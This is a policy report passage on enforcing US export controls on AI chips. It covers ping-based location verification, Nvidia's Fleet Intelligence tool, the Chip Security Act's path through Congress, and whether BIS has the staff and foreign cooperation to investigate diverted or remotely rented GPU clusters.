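Location verification checks the chip itself. In a "ping-based" system, a trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. The chip signs the reply with a secret key in its hardware, so the server can identify the chip. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply comes back after two milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 400 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 200 kilometres of the server. Replies to several servers narrow the area.

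A quick reply can rule out a distant location, but a slow one does not prove that the chip is far away, because indirect cable routes and slow equipment also lengthen the delay. A chip that does not reply may have moved, broken down or lost its connection, and someone has to find out which.

Location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to distinguish Johor from mainland China, more than a thousand miles away, but perhaps not from Singapore, across a narrow strait. The Center also notes that the method cannot show who is using a chip. If it had worked perfectly in Jakarta, it would have confirmed that Indosat had all 2,304 chips without identifying INF.

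Nvidia introduced a tool of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. It uses server readings and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, which it said covered more than 100,000 data centre GPUs. Megaspeed alone reportedly imported about 136,000 units.

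The announcement gives no results, such as how many chips had stopped reporting or turned up in the wrong place, so there is no way to judge how well the tool detects diversion. Nvidia also did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that refused. Voltgrid News reports that the signed replies work only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, not on H100s or H200s. It also reports that a well-resourced opponent might be able to falsify a location.

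The requirement should cover Aolani and Datasection. It may not cover Indosat, a telecommunications company, and it leaves out American cloud companies with sites abroad. Bloomberg described the plan as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Nvidia is also setting up a team to assess the security risks of its customers. The team could do more than location data to identify strategic users if it also looks at whom those customers serve.

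### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some check for diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the bill would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips exported or transferred abroad. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", as far as practicable.

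The Act's mechanism could be a facility inspection, a company's own attestation or a ping-based signal, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Commerce Department would choose, so the Act might lead only to periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The criticism is sound because a company that knows the date can prepare.

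The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia representatives had assured him in technical discussions that they could do the tracking. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Nvidia's announcement about Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later makes his account more credible.

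Nvidia has confirmed that the tracking tool could indicate which country a chip is in, but would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

By July 2026, members of Congress wanted to add the Act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill. Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the measures on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Donald Trump would have to sign almost anything in that bill because he wants the defence spending (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026).

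On 8 December, negotiators released a text that included the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which covers chipmaking equipment, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on it, so the Chip Security Act was not yet law. The Remote Access Security Act, which deals with users, is not among the three. Congress was therefore closer to requiring companies to track chips than to giving BIS clear authority over the people who use them remotely.

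### Does BIS have the staff and the foreign help?

BIS said in November that it had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Its enforcement staff handle every kind of controlled export, not just chips. In the example of 2,000 clusters, a regulator that investigated every cluster with the first signal would have 270 cases. If each case took one investigator three months, the cases would take about 68 years of work, or three-quarters of what 90 officers can do in a year. Investigating only the clusters with two independent signals would reduce this to about 21 years but miss 36 of the 100 ghost clusters.

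BIS can use its staff more effectively by investigating the largest sites first. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia and Datasection's three contracts would together provide about 175,000 H100-equivalents, or about 17% of ChinaTalk's median estimate for all Chinese rentals, although some of these chips were not yet running. A few dozen thorough investigations could cover a large part of the market. Monitoring every foreign cluster above the 12 million TPP threshold would be much harder, unless owners had to declare their main users and BIS checked only a sample.

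More officers would not solve every problem. BIS approved New Matrix while BIS's leaders were pressing for faster decisions, and it listed Megaspeed 17 months after agents interviewed the company's chief executive. Better evidence will not help much if officials lack the time to read it or the political support to act on it.

The work also requires unusual skills, since an investigator may have to read Chinese company records, follow payments through several banks and understand a cluster's usage logs. BIS could hire specialists or borrow them from the Treasury and the Justice Department, but the dispute between Commerce and the Treasury over the November rule suggests cooperation may be difficult even within the American government.

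Foreign governments have helped most when a company was already under suspicion. Singaporean police joined the inspection of Megaspeed, and the day after BIS listed the company, Malaysia advised its data centres to cut ties with it. Neither country has promised to tell BIS routinely who rents the chips in its data centres. BIS has threatened penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, but it could also offer faster licences to those that collect and audit main-user declarations. Malaysia would then have a commercial reason to cooperate, and its own officials would control most of the information.

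BIS can expect little help from China, where many of the customers keep their records. If Tencent is Datasection's undisclosed customer, American officials will probably have to establish this from records in Japan, such as NowNaw's contracts, its bank statements, and the clusters' usage logs.
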